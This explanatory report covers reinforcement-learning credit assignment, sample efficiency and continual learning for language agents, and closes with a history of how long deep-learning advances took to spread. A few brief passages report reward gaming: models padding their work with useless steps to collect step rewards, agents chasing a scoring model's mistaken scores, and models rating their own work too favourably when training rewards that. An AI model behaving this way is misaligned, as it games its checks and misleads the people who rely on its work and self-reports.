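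Longer tasks leave more room for actions to be credited or blamed by accident. A hard competition problem takes one continuous answer of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, whereas agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one set of software repair tasks that Zhang cites. If an attempt fails because of a wrong command in turn 3, the dozens of sensible commands after it get the same blame. Researchers who trained agents this way observed an "echo trap", their term for agents repeating the same action because the training signal was too noisy to show that the repetition was useless.

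### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a single pass or fail can teach. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A result that the model could have predicted carries little information. Patel compares this, in *bits per sample*, with supervised learning, in which the model is given the right answer and gains −log₂ p bits. The table also shows how often a group of eight rollouts would contain both successes and failures. If all eight have the same reward, every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from them.

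| Chance of success | Most a pass or fail can teach | From seeing the right answer | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 bits | 16.6 bits | 0.008% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits | 8% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits | 57% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 99% |

The first row roughly describes an untrained model completing "The sky is" from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. By trial and error, it would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of guessing "blue" at least once. Supervised learning gives it the word the first time. Patel argues that if each tenfold improvement takes about the same computation, a model spends most of its training at low success rates. That assumption is doubtful at high success rates, where going from 90% to 99% can be as hard as all the earlier improvement.

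Patel's chart also shows RL overtaking supervised learning above a 50% success rate, which can't be right on average, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out whether an attempt matched it. The limit on how much information a pass/fail reward can give falls again as the model gets better, and is back to 0.08 bits at a 99% success rate. This matters for employers who want an error rate well below 1%.

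These figures are per attempt, so the longer the attempt, the less information the model gains per token. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that a model gains about 3 bits per token late in pretraining, but less than a millionth of a bit per token in RL when a task takes a million tokens. Ord concludes that RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He also notes that the available information is only an upper limit on learning, that scoring partial success would raise this limit, and that much of the information in internet text is of little use.

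*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) addresses why RL works very well despite providing so little information. A few hundred to a few thousand training steps can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly, and ten steps often produce a clear gain. The post argues that pretraining gives information about every next word, most of which is irrelevant to the task, while the single bit from RL concerns exactly what the developer wants. As evidence, it notes that training a model to predict every token of its own successful rollouts supplies far more bits but works less well than RL.

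That is a good answer to the claim that RL can't teach much of value, but it doesn't make RL sample-efficient by human standards. Each training step uses many rollouts, so ten steps with the batch size of 1,024 in *DeepSeekMath* would take about 10,000. According to the post, RL still can't teach anything that requires a great many bits, such as a language.

An update that carries little information and changes only what affected the result is less likely to overwrite other skills. Patel now thinks this may be a strength of RL for systems that have to keep learning. The same narrowness may explain why RL improves models so unevenly. Ord expects RL to make models very good at the skills developers train, but to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs.

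*sft v rl* (2025) points out that giving one bit per attempt is a design choice, and that rewards for individual tokens could carry information in proportion to the length of the attempt. But it is hard to work out what those rewards should be.

### Ways to give finer credit

Zhang reviewed 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, most of which propose ways to divide the credit for an outcome. Developers had tested the methods on tasks of about 5 to 30 turns, usually with a clear success or failure at the end. Zhang calls credit assignment "largely unsolved" where the final score is uncertain or subjective, and the obstacle differs by method.

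Some researchers have brought back learned value functions, but for whole turns instead of tokens. ArCHer (2024) trains one model to estimate the value of each turn and uses those estimates to train the agent's choice of words within the turn. AgentPRM (2025) learns its values by temporal differences, so it doesn't have to rerun the environment from every step. Its developers reported that it needed an eighth as much experience as a method that reruns it. SWEET-RL, from Meta, gives the value model the correct answer during training but withholds it from the agent. However, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that value functions generally do worse than GRPO-style methods on language models. A value function also has to learn from final outcomes, so a job that produces only a handful of ambiguous ones a year provides very little training data.

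Another approach rewards individual steps. In mathematics, a program can judge a step by having the model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A second model can then learn to predict these scores. SPRO (2025) instead removes a step and measures how much less likely the correct answer becomes, and it reported 3.4 times the training efficiency of ordinary GRPO. Models can exploit step rewards, however. If training adds up the step scores, a model may learn to pad its work with safe steps that achieve nothing. PURE (2025) therefore values a piece of reasoning by its worst remaining step. Patel cites DeepSeek's experience with its R1 model as evidence that useful step rewards are hard to design.

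*VICT* (2026) assigns credit to an agent's actions by using the program that checks the final result. A shopping task might require the right product, the right colour and a price below a limit. VICT traces each of these checks back to the actions that satisfied it, and gives no extra credit where the evidence is unclear. It did substantially better than training on the outcome alone in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. But it requires a checking program. For planning and communication, some developers ask a language model to score each turn. This approach could extend to work that no program can check, but the agent would then learn to do whatever the model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong.

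The most direct remedy is to restart from intermediate points. VinePPO (2025) goes back to a point in the model's reasoning, generates several new continuations and counts how many succeed. If 2 out of 10 succeed from just before a step and 7 out of 10 from just after it, the step was valuable. This method estimates a step's value from actual outcomes instead of an unreliable value model, but it requires many extra continuations. It works less well for agents, because a web page may have changed since the first attempt and resetting a software environment can take minutes. In most jobs, going back to an earlier point is impossible. Patel argues that this is one reason AI learned to operate ordinary websites more slowly than it learned to program. A thousand agents can each practise on their own copy of a code repository, but Amazon will block that many agents from practising at its checkout.

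Some methods need less compute because they compare rollouts that a developer already has. GiGPO (2025) finds points where different rollouts reached the same situation and compares the actions the model took next. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines this step-by-step credit with credit for the whole attempt, weighting the two by how improbable the model's own response was. Its method had the highest average success of the methods compared on ALFWorld and WebShop. Such comparisons still need several attempts at the same task.

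Hindsight methods assign credit without rerunning the task, by having a language model read the full record after the attempt and judge what each turn contributed. In HCAPO (2026), the model considers hypothetical alternatives to each turn, and in C3 (2026) it estimates what would have happened if the agent had taken a standard action instead. A person does something similar when thinking over a lost customer, and this approach is the best suited to events that happen only once. Its weakness is that the model doesn't test the alternatives. Zhang notes that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from skill, and that the scores are guesses until somebody compares them with real reruns. Some versions also need the correct answer, which CriticSearch gives to the critic that judges its search agent's turns.

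### A model that cites its own best steps

In the simplest form of self-criticism, a model comments on each of its own steps and training turns the comments into rewards. The model may overrate itself, however. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to control this in *Self-Credit* by checking the model's self-assessments against results. Their agents answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents over dozens of turns. When the context window fills, the agent writes a summary and cites the turns that supplied important evidence.

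Training then compares the citations across rollouts of the same question. If at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cite similar turns, those turns get extra credit. If at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones cite them, they get extra blame. If both successful and failed rollouts cite them, they get no extra credit, so a model can't gain much by citing everything.

Yin and colleagues trained on 747 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and tested on another 83. These are the results for a model with 32 billion parameters:

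| Training method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 10.8% |
| GRPO | 33.3% |
| Summaries, with equal credit for all turns | 36.9% |
| GiGPO | 38.2% |
| Self-Credit with randomly chosen citations | 38.6% |
| Self-Credit without comparing rollouts | 41.0% |
| Self-Credit applied to all turns | 42.2% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% |

About 4 of the 14 points gained over GRPO could come from the summaries alone, which would leave about 10 for better credit assignment. The model's judgement helped, since applying the method to all turns gave 42.2% accuracy. Checking that judgement against results helped at least as much. When Yin and colleagues removed only the extra blame for repeated failures, accuracy fell to 34.9%, below the version with summaries and equal credit.

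The test is so small that one question is worth 1.2 points, so Self-Credit's lead over the best rival method, which scored 41.4%, is about five questions, though Yin and colleagues averaged three training runs. Methods also don't transfer reliably. GiGPO beat GRPO here, but when Yin and colleagues trained a smaller model for web research, GiGPO scored 13.3% on one test, compared with 34.3% for GRPO and 23.4% for the untrained model. Self-Credit did best on that test too, at 39.2%. Its agents take about 39 turns per question in BrowseComp-Plus, more than in most earlier tests, but every question has a known answer and the agent can try it as often as the developer likes.

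The wider evidence has similar gaps. Of 42 papers that Zhang examined closely, only 10 repeated their training runs to see how much results vary by chance. Few papers on agents use the same tests. Nobody has systematically measured whether a developer with a fixed budget gets better results from finer credit or from more rollouts. Zhang guesses that finer credit is worthwhile on long tasks, which seems plausible, since the noise from giving every action the same credit tends to grow with the number of actions.

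### One breakthrough or two?

Better credit assignment has already raised sample efficiency in experiments. Yin and colleagues' methods all trained on the same 747 questions, and the one with finer credit assignment learned more from them. AgentPRM's eightfold saving is another example. These gains are small compared with a gap of a thousandfold or more between AI and people, but they come from only two or three years of work on language agents.

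However, most of the measured gap in data needs between models and people arises in pretraining, where temporal credit assignment is barely a problem. Each prediction is immediately compared with the actual next token, and backpropagation calculates how every weight affected the error. Models still need far more text than a person does, and knowing exactly which past action caused which result would not change that. Conversely, a system could learn a rule from a single correction and still be unable to identify which of last year's decisions lost a customer.

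The structural problem is harder to separate from sample efficiency. Backpropagation finds the change that reduces the error on the current example, but an efficient learner needs the change that turns one example into a general rule. A method that found such changes would be a breakthrough in both credit assignment and sample efficiency. As far as published work shows, no replacement for backpropagation is close. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes years of attempts to find approximations to backpropagation that real neurons could carry out. These approximations worked in small networks but failed in large ones.

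A single advance might also solve both sample efficiency and credit assignment if it gave AI a better understanding of causes. In *bits per sample*, Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting a second company. Very little of what she learned from her first company came from the single bit of information about whether it succeeded. She learned from what she saw while running it, which changed her understanding of how customers, staff and investors behave. That understanding lets her learn from few examples and work out which of her decisions mattered. An AI system that could build a similar understanding from limited experience would need much less help from special methods for dividing up rewards. GRPO, by contrast, could improve for years without reducing the amount of text needed for pretraining.

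Whether sample efficiency and credit assignment need separate solutions matters to a forecaster who thinks AI must solve both problems before it can replace workers. If each solution has an even chance of arriving by 2030 and the two are independent, the chance of having both by then is 25%. If one idea would solve both problems, the chance is 50%.

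## Can AI systems learn a job while doing it?

Employees learn by doing the job. In 2025, Patel argued that this learning is important, drawing partly on his experience running a podcast business. He had spent over a hundred hours building small LLM tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the tools' work five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what the audience liked and what excited him.

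The LLMs did learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few suggestions were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and told the model what was wrong with its version, it made good suggestions for the next paragraph. By the end of the session, the model had lost what it learned. Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared, even with more data on each task.

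### Six months in a context window

One reply to Patel is that a new employee's first six months of experience could fit into the context window. Patel takes this seriously, and we can estimate how large the window would have to be.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a million-token context window, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, an employee working 40-hour weeks hears and reads about 2.1 million words in six months, or roughly 2.8 million tokens. The window would hold about the first nine weeks. But a working agent also fills the window with its own reasoning and commands. The software repair tests that Zhang cites averaged 131,000 tokens per task, so the window would have room for about seven tasks. Video takes far more space, about a million tokens an hour.

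Memory is a further constraint. For every token in the context, a model stores intermediate results that it looks up when it processes later tokens. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, these take up about 320 kilobytes per token. The weights store far less per token, because training squeezed 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each:

70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens = 0.075 bits per token

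Patel points out that a model stores 35 million times more information per token in its context than in its weights. The context keeps so much detail that a model can often follow a rule after reading it once, but each new token needs more memory. The weights take up the same 140 gigabytes however much the model learns, but a single example barely changes them.

| What the context holds | Tokens | Memory at 320 KB per token |
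|---|---|---|
| A full window in Claude Fable 5.2's size | 1 million | 320 gigabytes |
| Everything an employee hears and reads in six months | 2.8 million | 0.9 terabytes |
| Six months of working hours on video | 1 billion | 330 terabytes |

These figures compare memory use, and the difference in useful information is much smaller. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so most of the 320 kilobytes consists of results the model calculated from that token and the text before it. Newer designs can store less per token or look up only some of the earlier tokens. Patel doubts that architecture is the main obstacle.

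Long contexts also cost money each time the model uses them. Anthropic charges $0.20 to reread a million stored tokens, so an agent that took 1,000 steps a day with a million tokens in its context would cost $200 a day, excluding output. That cost matters for clerical work but much less for legal work. Amodei told Patel that models may also do worse on long contexts if developers trained them on shorter ones. Patel takes this as a sign that skill at short tasks doesn't automatically extend to long ones.

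### How much models improve during a long task

A large context window is useful only if the model learns from what is in it. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, measures how much AI agents improve over at least 12 hours of work on one task. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts take 57 hours on average to complete one. An agent can run its own tests freely and submit work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments. Nineteen tasks imitate white-collar work in fields such as finance and law, and many of these include rounds of client-style criticism.

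Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far, S, depends on the number of hours worked, t, as follows:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the highest score the agent would reach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how abruptly the score rises. For the five models tested, the formula explained at least 99.7% of the variation in the average score over time. Such a close fit is unsurprising, because a best-so-far score can only rise and averaging 134 of them gives a smooth curve. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well. On single tasks, agents often made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly.

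The returns from extra time fall quickly. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five, scored 39.0 out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve.

ByteDance's researchers compared generations of models on 18 tasks where all the models' first attempts scored about 7 points, and measured how much the scores improved over two hours. The gain rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). A trend line through the two best models at each date doubles roughly every three months. Newer models didn't consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions beat their previous best score.

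That is fast progress, but it was measured on 18 tasks and over seven months of releases. The gain also can't keep doubling for long, because the maximum score is 100.

An agent that works longer might score higher only because it has more chances to get lucky. To test this, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or as six fresh two-hour attempts with only the best one counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the fresh attempts 36.1. Some of this 6.9-point difference must come from experience, but an agent that starts afresh also loses its half-finished work, so the test doesn't isolate learning. In a separate comparison on 42 tasks, expanding the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million raised the score after twelve hours by 4.4 points.

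The agents also got much more feedback than most employees do. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions in twelve hours, and only 27 improved its best score by 0.1 points or more.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, compares the number of actions that AI and people need. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring formula for each level:

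score = (person's actions / AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The formula compares the AI with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. An AI that needs twice as many actions as that player scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking between actions doesn't count against the score.

In March every leading model scored below 1%. The table shows how much scores have risen since. In the standard set-up used for the later results, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up also preserves the model's reasoning between actions and condenses long sessions.

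| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. It did this by working out the game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them. So AI now learns this kind of game, within a session, from about as little experience as people do.

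Preserving a model's reasoning between actions makes a large difference to its score on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, while OpenAI's own test kept it. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, which can write itself notes in the standard set-up, scores 30 points lower there than when its reasoning is kept. This supports Patel's complaint that notes leave out too much. It also supports the view that better memory within a session will make up for frozen weights, at least when the whole job fits into one session.

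Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's jump with its much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5's output listed the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but the model did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Quickly learning a new game in a familiar genre is still useful, because much office work is similar across firms, but it is weaker evidence of how well a model would learn a job at a firm with unusual practices.

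### Why ordinary fine-tuning causes forgetting

The most obvious way to make a session's lessons permanent is to fine-tune the model on the transcript, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning risks catastrophic forgetting because many skills share the same weights.

A network with two weights can show the problem. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it has learned to give 2 for the inputs 1 and 1. Now it trains on a new example, in which the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. The second input is 0, so the second weight doesn't affect the error, and training raises only the first weight, to 3. The network gets the new example right, but it now gives 4 for the old one instead of 2.

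Weights of 3 and −1 would have handled both examples. Training didn't find them because it was reducing the error on only the new example. Mixing old examples into the training, which researchers call replay, would help. But it takes extra computation, and a firm that rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't have the data the model was originally trained on.

Patel adds that the transcript is the wrong thing to learn. People get better at a job by learning a handful of lessons, not by memorising every word said at work, and a transcript doesn't mark which parts contain those lessons.

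### Copying a session's lessons into the weights

*On-policy self-distillation* tries to extract just those lessons. It relies on the observation, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, that a model can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can write one unaided. The same model plays two parts, a teacher that can see the session and a student that can't:

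1. The student attempts a task with only the information it would have in ordinary use.
2. The teacher reads the student's attempt with the session, a correction or a worked answer in its context. At each token, it calculates how probable it would have made every possible next token.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and leaves the teacher's predictions fixed during that step.
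4. After enough attempts, the developer removes the session from the context and keeps the new weights.

Take the analyst's rule that refunds belong to the month of the original sale. Suppose a customer bought something in July and got the money back in September. At the point where the report names the month, the student gives September a probability of 80% and July 20%. The teacher, which has seen the manager's correction, gives them 5% and 95%. A common measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities is

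sum of student's probability × log₂(student's probability / teacher's probability)

Here the KL divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.95), or about 2.75 bits. Where the two agree, such as on the report's grammar, it is zero and there is nothing to correct. The training signal therefore concentrates on what the model learned in the session, which should protect older skills. Unlike GRPO, the method gives feedback on every token and needs no program to check the result.

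*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) used the method to teach a model new facts from articles. The model answered 89% of questions correctly when the teacher had seen both the article and a worked answer, and 75% when it had seen only the article. This difference matters for jobs because a firm's records contain many documents but few worked answers. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) notes that the method causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning.

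Distillation also works for agents that learn from their own attempts. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a model played six text-based games four times each, distilled the experience into its weights, cleared its context and repeated the process. After five rounds, or 20 attempts per game, its average score had risen from 7.1 to 47.0. A typical reinforcement learning run uses thousands of attempts. However, the model was tested on the same games it had practised.

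The method works poorly when the student is far from the right behaviour. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) found that the student learned very little from tasks it failed on every attempt, because its own attempts never came near a solution. It learned much more when it imitated attempts the teacher wrote, but that is closer to ordinary fine-tuning and probably protects less against forgetting. Patel describes a compromise in which the teacher rewrites an attempt from the student's first mistake onwards.

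A more basic limit is that the student can learn only what the teacher worked out from its context. If the teacher wrongly concludes that a customer left because of the price, distillation makes the mistake permanent.

### Other ways to keep learning

*Test-time training* changes a model's weights for the problem at hand. ARC's older picture puzzles come with a few worked examples. A program rotates and recolours these to make more, and the model trains on them briefly before it answers. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that this made models up to six times as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning did. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, and Faisal partly credits adaptation during the test. But entrants usually discard the changes after each puzzle, so solving one doesn't make the model better at later ones.

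*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that updated its weights while it worked and kept the changes. Each situation it faced occurred only once, as in a real job. The agent stored its attempts and trained on them repeatedly, which proved essential for learning from so few. Updating the weights helped more with later situations than in-context learning did, and the agent forgot less. The test covered only one kind of task, a contest against an adversary.

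Other researchers design networks whose parts learn at different speeds. Google's Titans design (2024) has a memory module whose weights change as the model reads, and change more when the text is surprising. These *fast weights* take up the same amount of space however long the text is. Titans could find single facts in texts of more than two million tokens, which is much easier than learning a job from them. In Google's later work on *nested learning*, some parts of a network update often and others rarely. *Language Models Need Sleep* proposes that a model also periodically consolidate its recent memories into its weights.

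The most speculative idea is what Patel calls dreaming. After a week at a firm, a model would build simulations of the work and practise in them overnight, much as EfficientZero does with Atari games. In 2025 Patel thought that letting a model build its own practice problems from feedback "just sounds really hard". He now thinks it could become a major use of computing power. The results so far come from games and simulated robots. Simulating a firm's customers would be harder, because their behaviour is part of what the model has to learn.

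In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt identified a related weakness. People learn at work largely by noticing for themselves that something went well or badly, but current models judge their own work less reliably, especially once training rewards them for judging it favourably. He thinks this difference is one of degree and is shrinking.

### What companies have deployed

The best-known product that learns from use is Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. The feedback arrives within seconds, and the model is trained on the same objective for every user. As of his 2026 writing, Patel had not seen any product that learned different weights for different users, because one person's sessions don't provide enough data.

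The leading general models still have frozen weights, so their built-in knowledge becomes outdated. Claude Fable 5.2 has knowledge up to June 2026, and Anthropic has said it won't retire the model before November 2027. By then, the model's newest built-in knowledge will be 17 months old.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) explains why organisations avoid updating the weights of a deployed agent. Updating them requires training equipment and new safety tests for each version, and the agent may forget things it had learned. The paper tests a less demanding alternative, in which the system turns feedback on each piece of work into short written lessons and looks up the relevant ones later. With one model, corrections raised the share of tasks it completed on a single try from 24.8% to 39.7%, though it still failed most of them. The model could already search all the organisation's policy documents,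 so the improvement came from things it hadn't learned by searching them.

Notes and weight updates may work best together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use saved experience. A model could then already be good at taking notes when a firm starts using it, like an experienced consultant starting with a new client.

### One firm's data

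AI is closer to learning some of a firm's practices than others. A model can learn an explicit rule, such as how to treat refunds, from one correction and a note that it finds again later. Existing products can do this, though not reliably.

Skills that nobody can easily write down are harder to learn on the job. The text-game experiment needed 20 attempts per game, with a score after each one. A monthly revenue report would take 20 months to provide that many attempts, and the manager's comments would be less clear than a score. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use feature. This approach could plausibly work for transcripts and clips, because a podcast produces hundreds of them and the editor's final version shows what was wrong with each draft.

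Patel imagines a product for the end of 2027 that works with someone for a week, gets a thumbs up or down and distils the week into its weights. Most of the components exist in experiments. A developer could train a small set of extra weights for each firm and leave the main model unchanged, which would keep one client's secrets from another. But each firm's model would then learn only from that firm and lose the advantage Patel expects to matter most, that every copy could learn from the experience of all the others.

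AI systems are furthest from being able to learn from events that happen once, have unclear causes, and show results months later. No model in these experiments spent months at a real firm and then did better work the next month because of what it had learned there.

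## How long have fundamental advances in deep learning taken, and what does that say about the next one?

Anyone who thinks AI needs a breakthrough in learning before it can replace workers has to guess when the breakthrough will come. Earlier advances can help with this guess because they show how long published ideas took to reach the leading systems and how long the field waited between one big advance and the next. If the method AI needs is already in a little-read paper, only the delay before people use it matters, but otherwise someone has to discover it first.

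### From first statement to standard practice

The table dates eight advances, though some of the dates are debatable by several years. A method counts as standard once the leading systems in at least one major field depend on it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training on tasks where a program checks the answer.

| Advance | First stated | First convincing result | Standard in leading systems | Years from first to last |
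|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | 1959 | 1992, backgammon | 2015, Atari games | 56 |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986, small networks | 2012, image recognition | 42 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017, language modelling | About 2024, large language models | 33 |
| Policy gradients | 1992 | 2016, Go | 2022, chatbots | 30 |
| LSTM | 1995 | 2009, handwriting recognition | 2015, speech recognition | 20 |
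| Attention | 2014 | 2014, translation | 2016, translation | 2 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017, translation | About 2019, language models | 2 |
| RLVR | 2022 | 2024, mathematics and code | 2025, reasoning models | 3 |

The first column is the most debatable, because successful ideas usually have precursors. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) describes a checkers program by Arthur Samuel that compared its rating of a position with the rating it got by looking several moves ahead. Because it learned from the difference, it could learn from every move. This is the core of temporal-difference learning, but Richard Sutton didn't state the general method until 1988. Counting from 1988 shortens the delay from 56 years to 27.

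Backpropagation has an even longer history. Engineers working on control problems used versions of it in the early 1960s. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a history by Jürgen Schmidhuber, the efficient version first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis that didn't mention neural networks, and Paul Werbos applied it to them in 1981. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it famous by showing that a network trained this way could learn useful features of its own. That paper didn't build on Werbos's work, and *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) recounts that several people invented the method independently. Rumelhart's group heard of a 1985 version by David Parker only after finding their own, and few people appreciated Werbos's work until Parker came across it.

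The five older advances took 20 to 56 years to become standard, and the three newer ones took two or three. Ideas probably spread faster now, but the table exaggerates the change because it can include an idea from 2014 only if that idea became standard within twelve years. Another idea from 2014 may not become standard until 2045, and nobody would know to include it yet.

### Computation, data and disbelief

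Backpropagation became famous in 1986, but by the end of the decade, Schmidhuber writes, extra layers often brought no visible benefit. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter traced this to the error signal, which tends to shrink or grow exponentially as it passes back through the layers. If each layer halves the signal, only about a millionth of it is left after twenty layers, and the early weights hardly change. LSTMs avoided this problem for sequences by giving the signal a path it could travel without shrinking. Guessing the weights at random solved some of the standard test problems faster than several rival methods for learning over long delays.

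Much of the rest of the delay was due to a lack of computing power. Researchers began running neural networks on graphics chips in the mid-2000s, and deep networks started to win pattern-recognition contests in 2009. Most of the winners up to 2014 used ordinary backpropagation, without the preliminary training that many researchers had thought deep networks needed.

Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* argues instead that a lack of suitable data delayed breakthroughs. It compares the ages of the algorithms and data sets behind six celebrated results, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015. On average, the algorithms were 18 years old and the data sets less than three. GoogLeNet, for example, classified images in 2014 using a type of network that was 25 years old and a collection of labelled pictures that was four years old. The essay suggests that the algorithms for the next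 breakthroughs may already exist but lack the right data.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because whichever ingredient arrives last will always be the newest, and because people often assemble a data set when they think a problem has become solvable. In some of the six cases, the data were clearly not the main obstacle. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue relied mostly on special chips that examined some 200 million positions a second, and the Atari "data set" was a collection of games to practise on. Still, Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* finds a similar pattern in more recent advances, each of which let models learn from a new source of data. It predicts that the next breakthrough will be something researchers have known about for a while.

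Disbelief also slowed progress. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of single-layer networks, which discouraged some researchers from studying neural networks. Schmidhuber finds this surprising, because researchers had been training multi-layer networks since 1965.

The first and third obstacles would hinder a new learning method less today, because AI companies have far more computing power than anyone had in 1990 and would pay a great deal for AI that learns on the job. Data may still be a serious obstacle, because nobody has a large collection of records that show how people in ordinary jobs learned from their mistakes over a year. Experiments would also be slow. Each test of whether an AI can learn from results that take six months to appear would itself take six months, unless somebody can simulate the job well.

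### Ideas that are missing from the table

A table of successes leaves out failed ideas and unsolved problems, such as catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989. They taught a network sums that involved adding one, then sums that involved adding two, and it forgot the first set almost completely. The next year, Roger Ratcliff found the same problem in networks of various types and sizes. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* credits their two papers with bringing the problem to the field's attention, more than five years after it could have been discovered. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that deep networks still had almost no ability to learn continually.

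This problem has gone 37 years without an entry in the last column. Leaving out such unfinished waits makes the typical wait look too short, just as an average lifespan would if it counted only people who had already died. But tracing each success back to its earliest precursor makes the waits look too long. Nobody knows how far these two biases cancel out, so an average of the last column would be a poor forecast of the next wait.

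Researchers also later abandoned some apparent breakthroughs. In 2006 a method for training deep networks one layer at a time, without labelled examples, revived interest in deep learning. Within about six years most of the best systems no longer used it. A forecaster in 2007 would probably have called it the breakthrough, and would have been partly right, because it persuaded people that deep networks could work.

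### Did the advances come as jumps?

Trends in AI performance give forecasters some warning of breakthroughs that come as many small steps, but little warning of those that cause sudden jumps in what AI can do. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, searched history for sudden jumps in technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). The group extended each past trend and measured how many years of ordinary progress had come at once. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

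AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) examined 38 trends and found only ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. One was the invention of nuclear weapons. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful by weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. On average, each trend had about one jump of more than a century per thousand years, but AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the true rate is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, but suspected that even four was too high.

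Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. The image recognition trend includes AlexNet, the 2012 network that convinced most of the field that deep learning worked. AlexNet cut the best error rate in the annual ImageNet contest by roughly ten percentage points, after a fall of about two and a half the year before. That is about four years of progress in one, though the earlier trend has only two data points. A jump of four years is well short of ten, but it would still matter a great deal to a forecaster choosing between 2028 and 2032.

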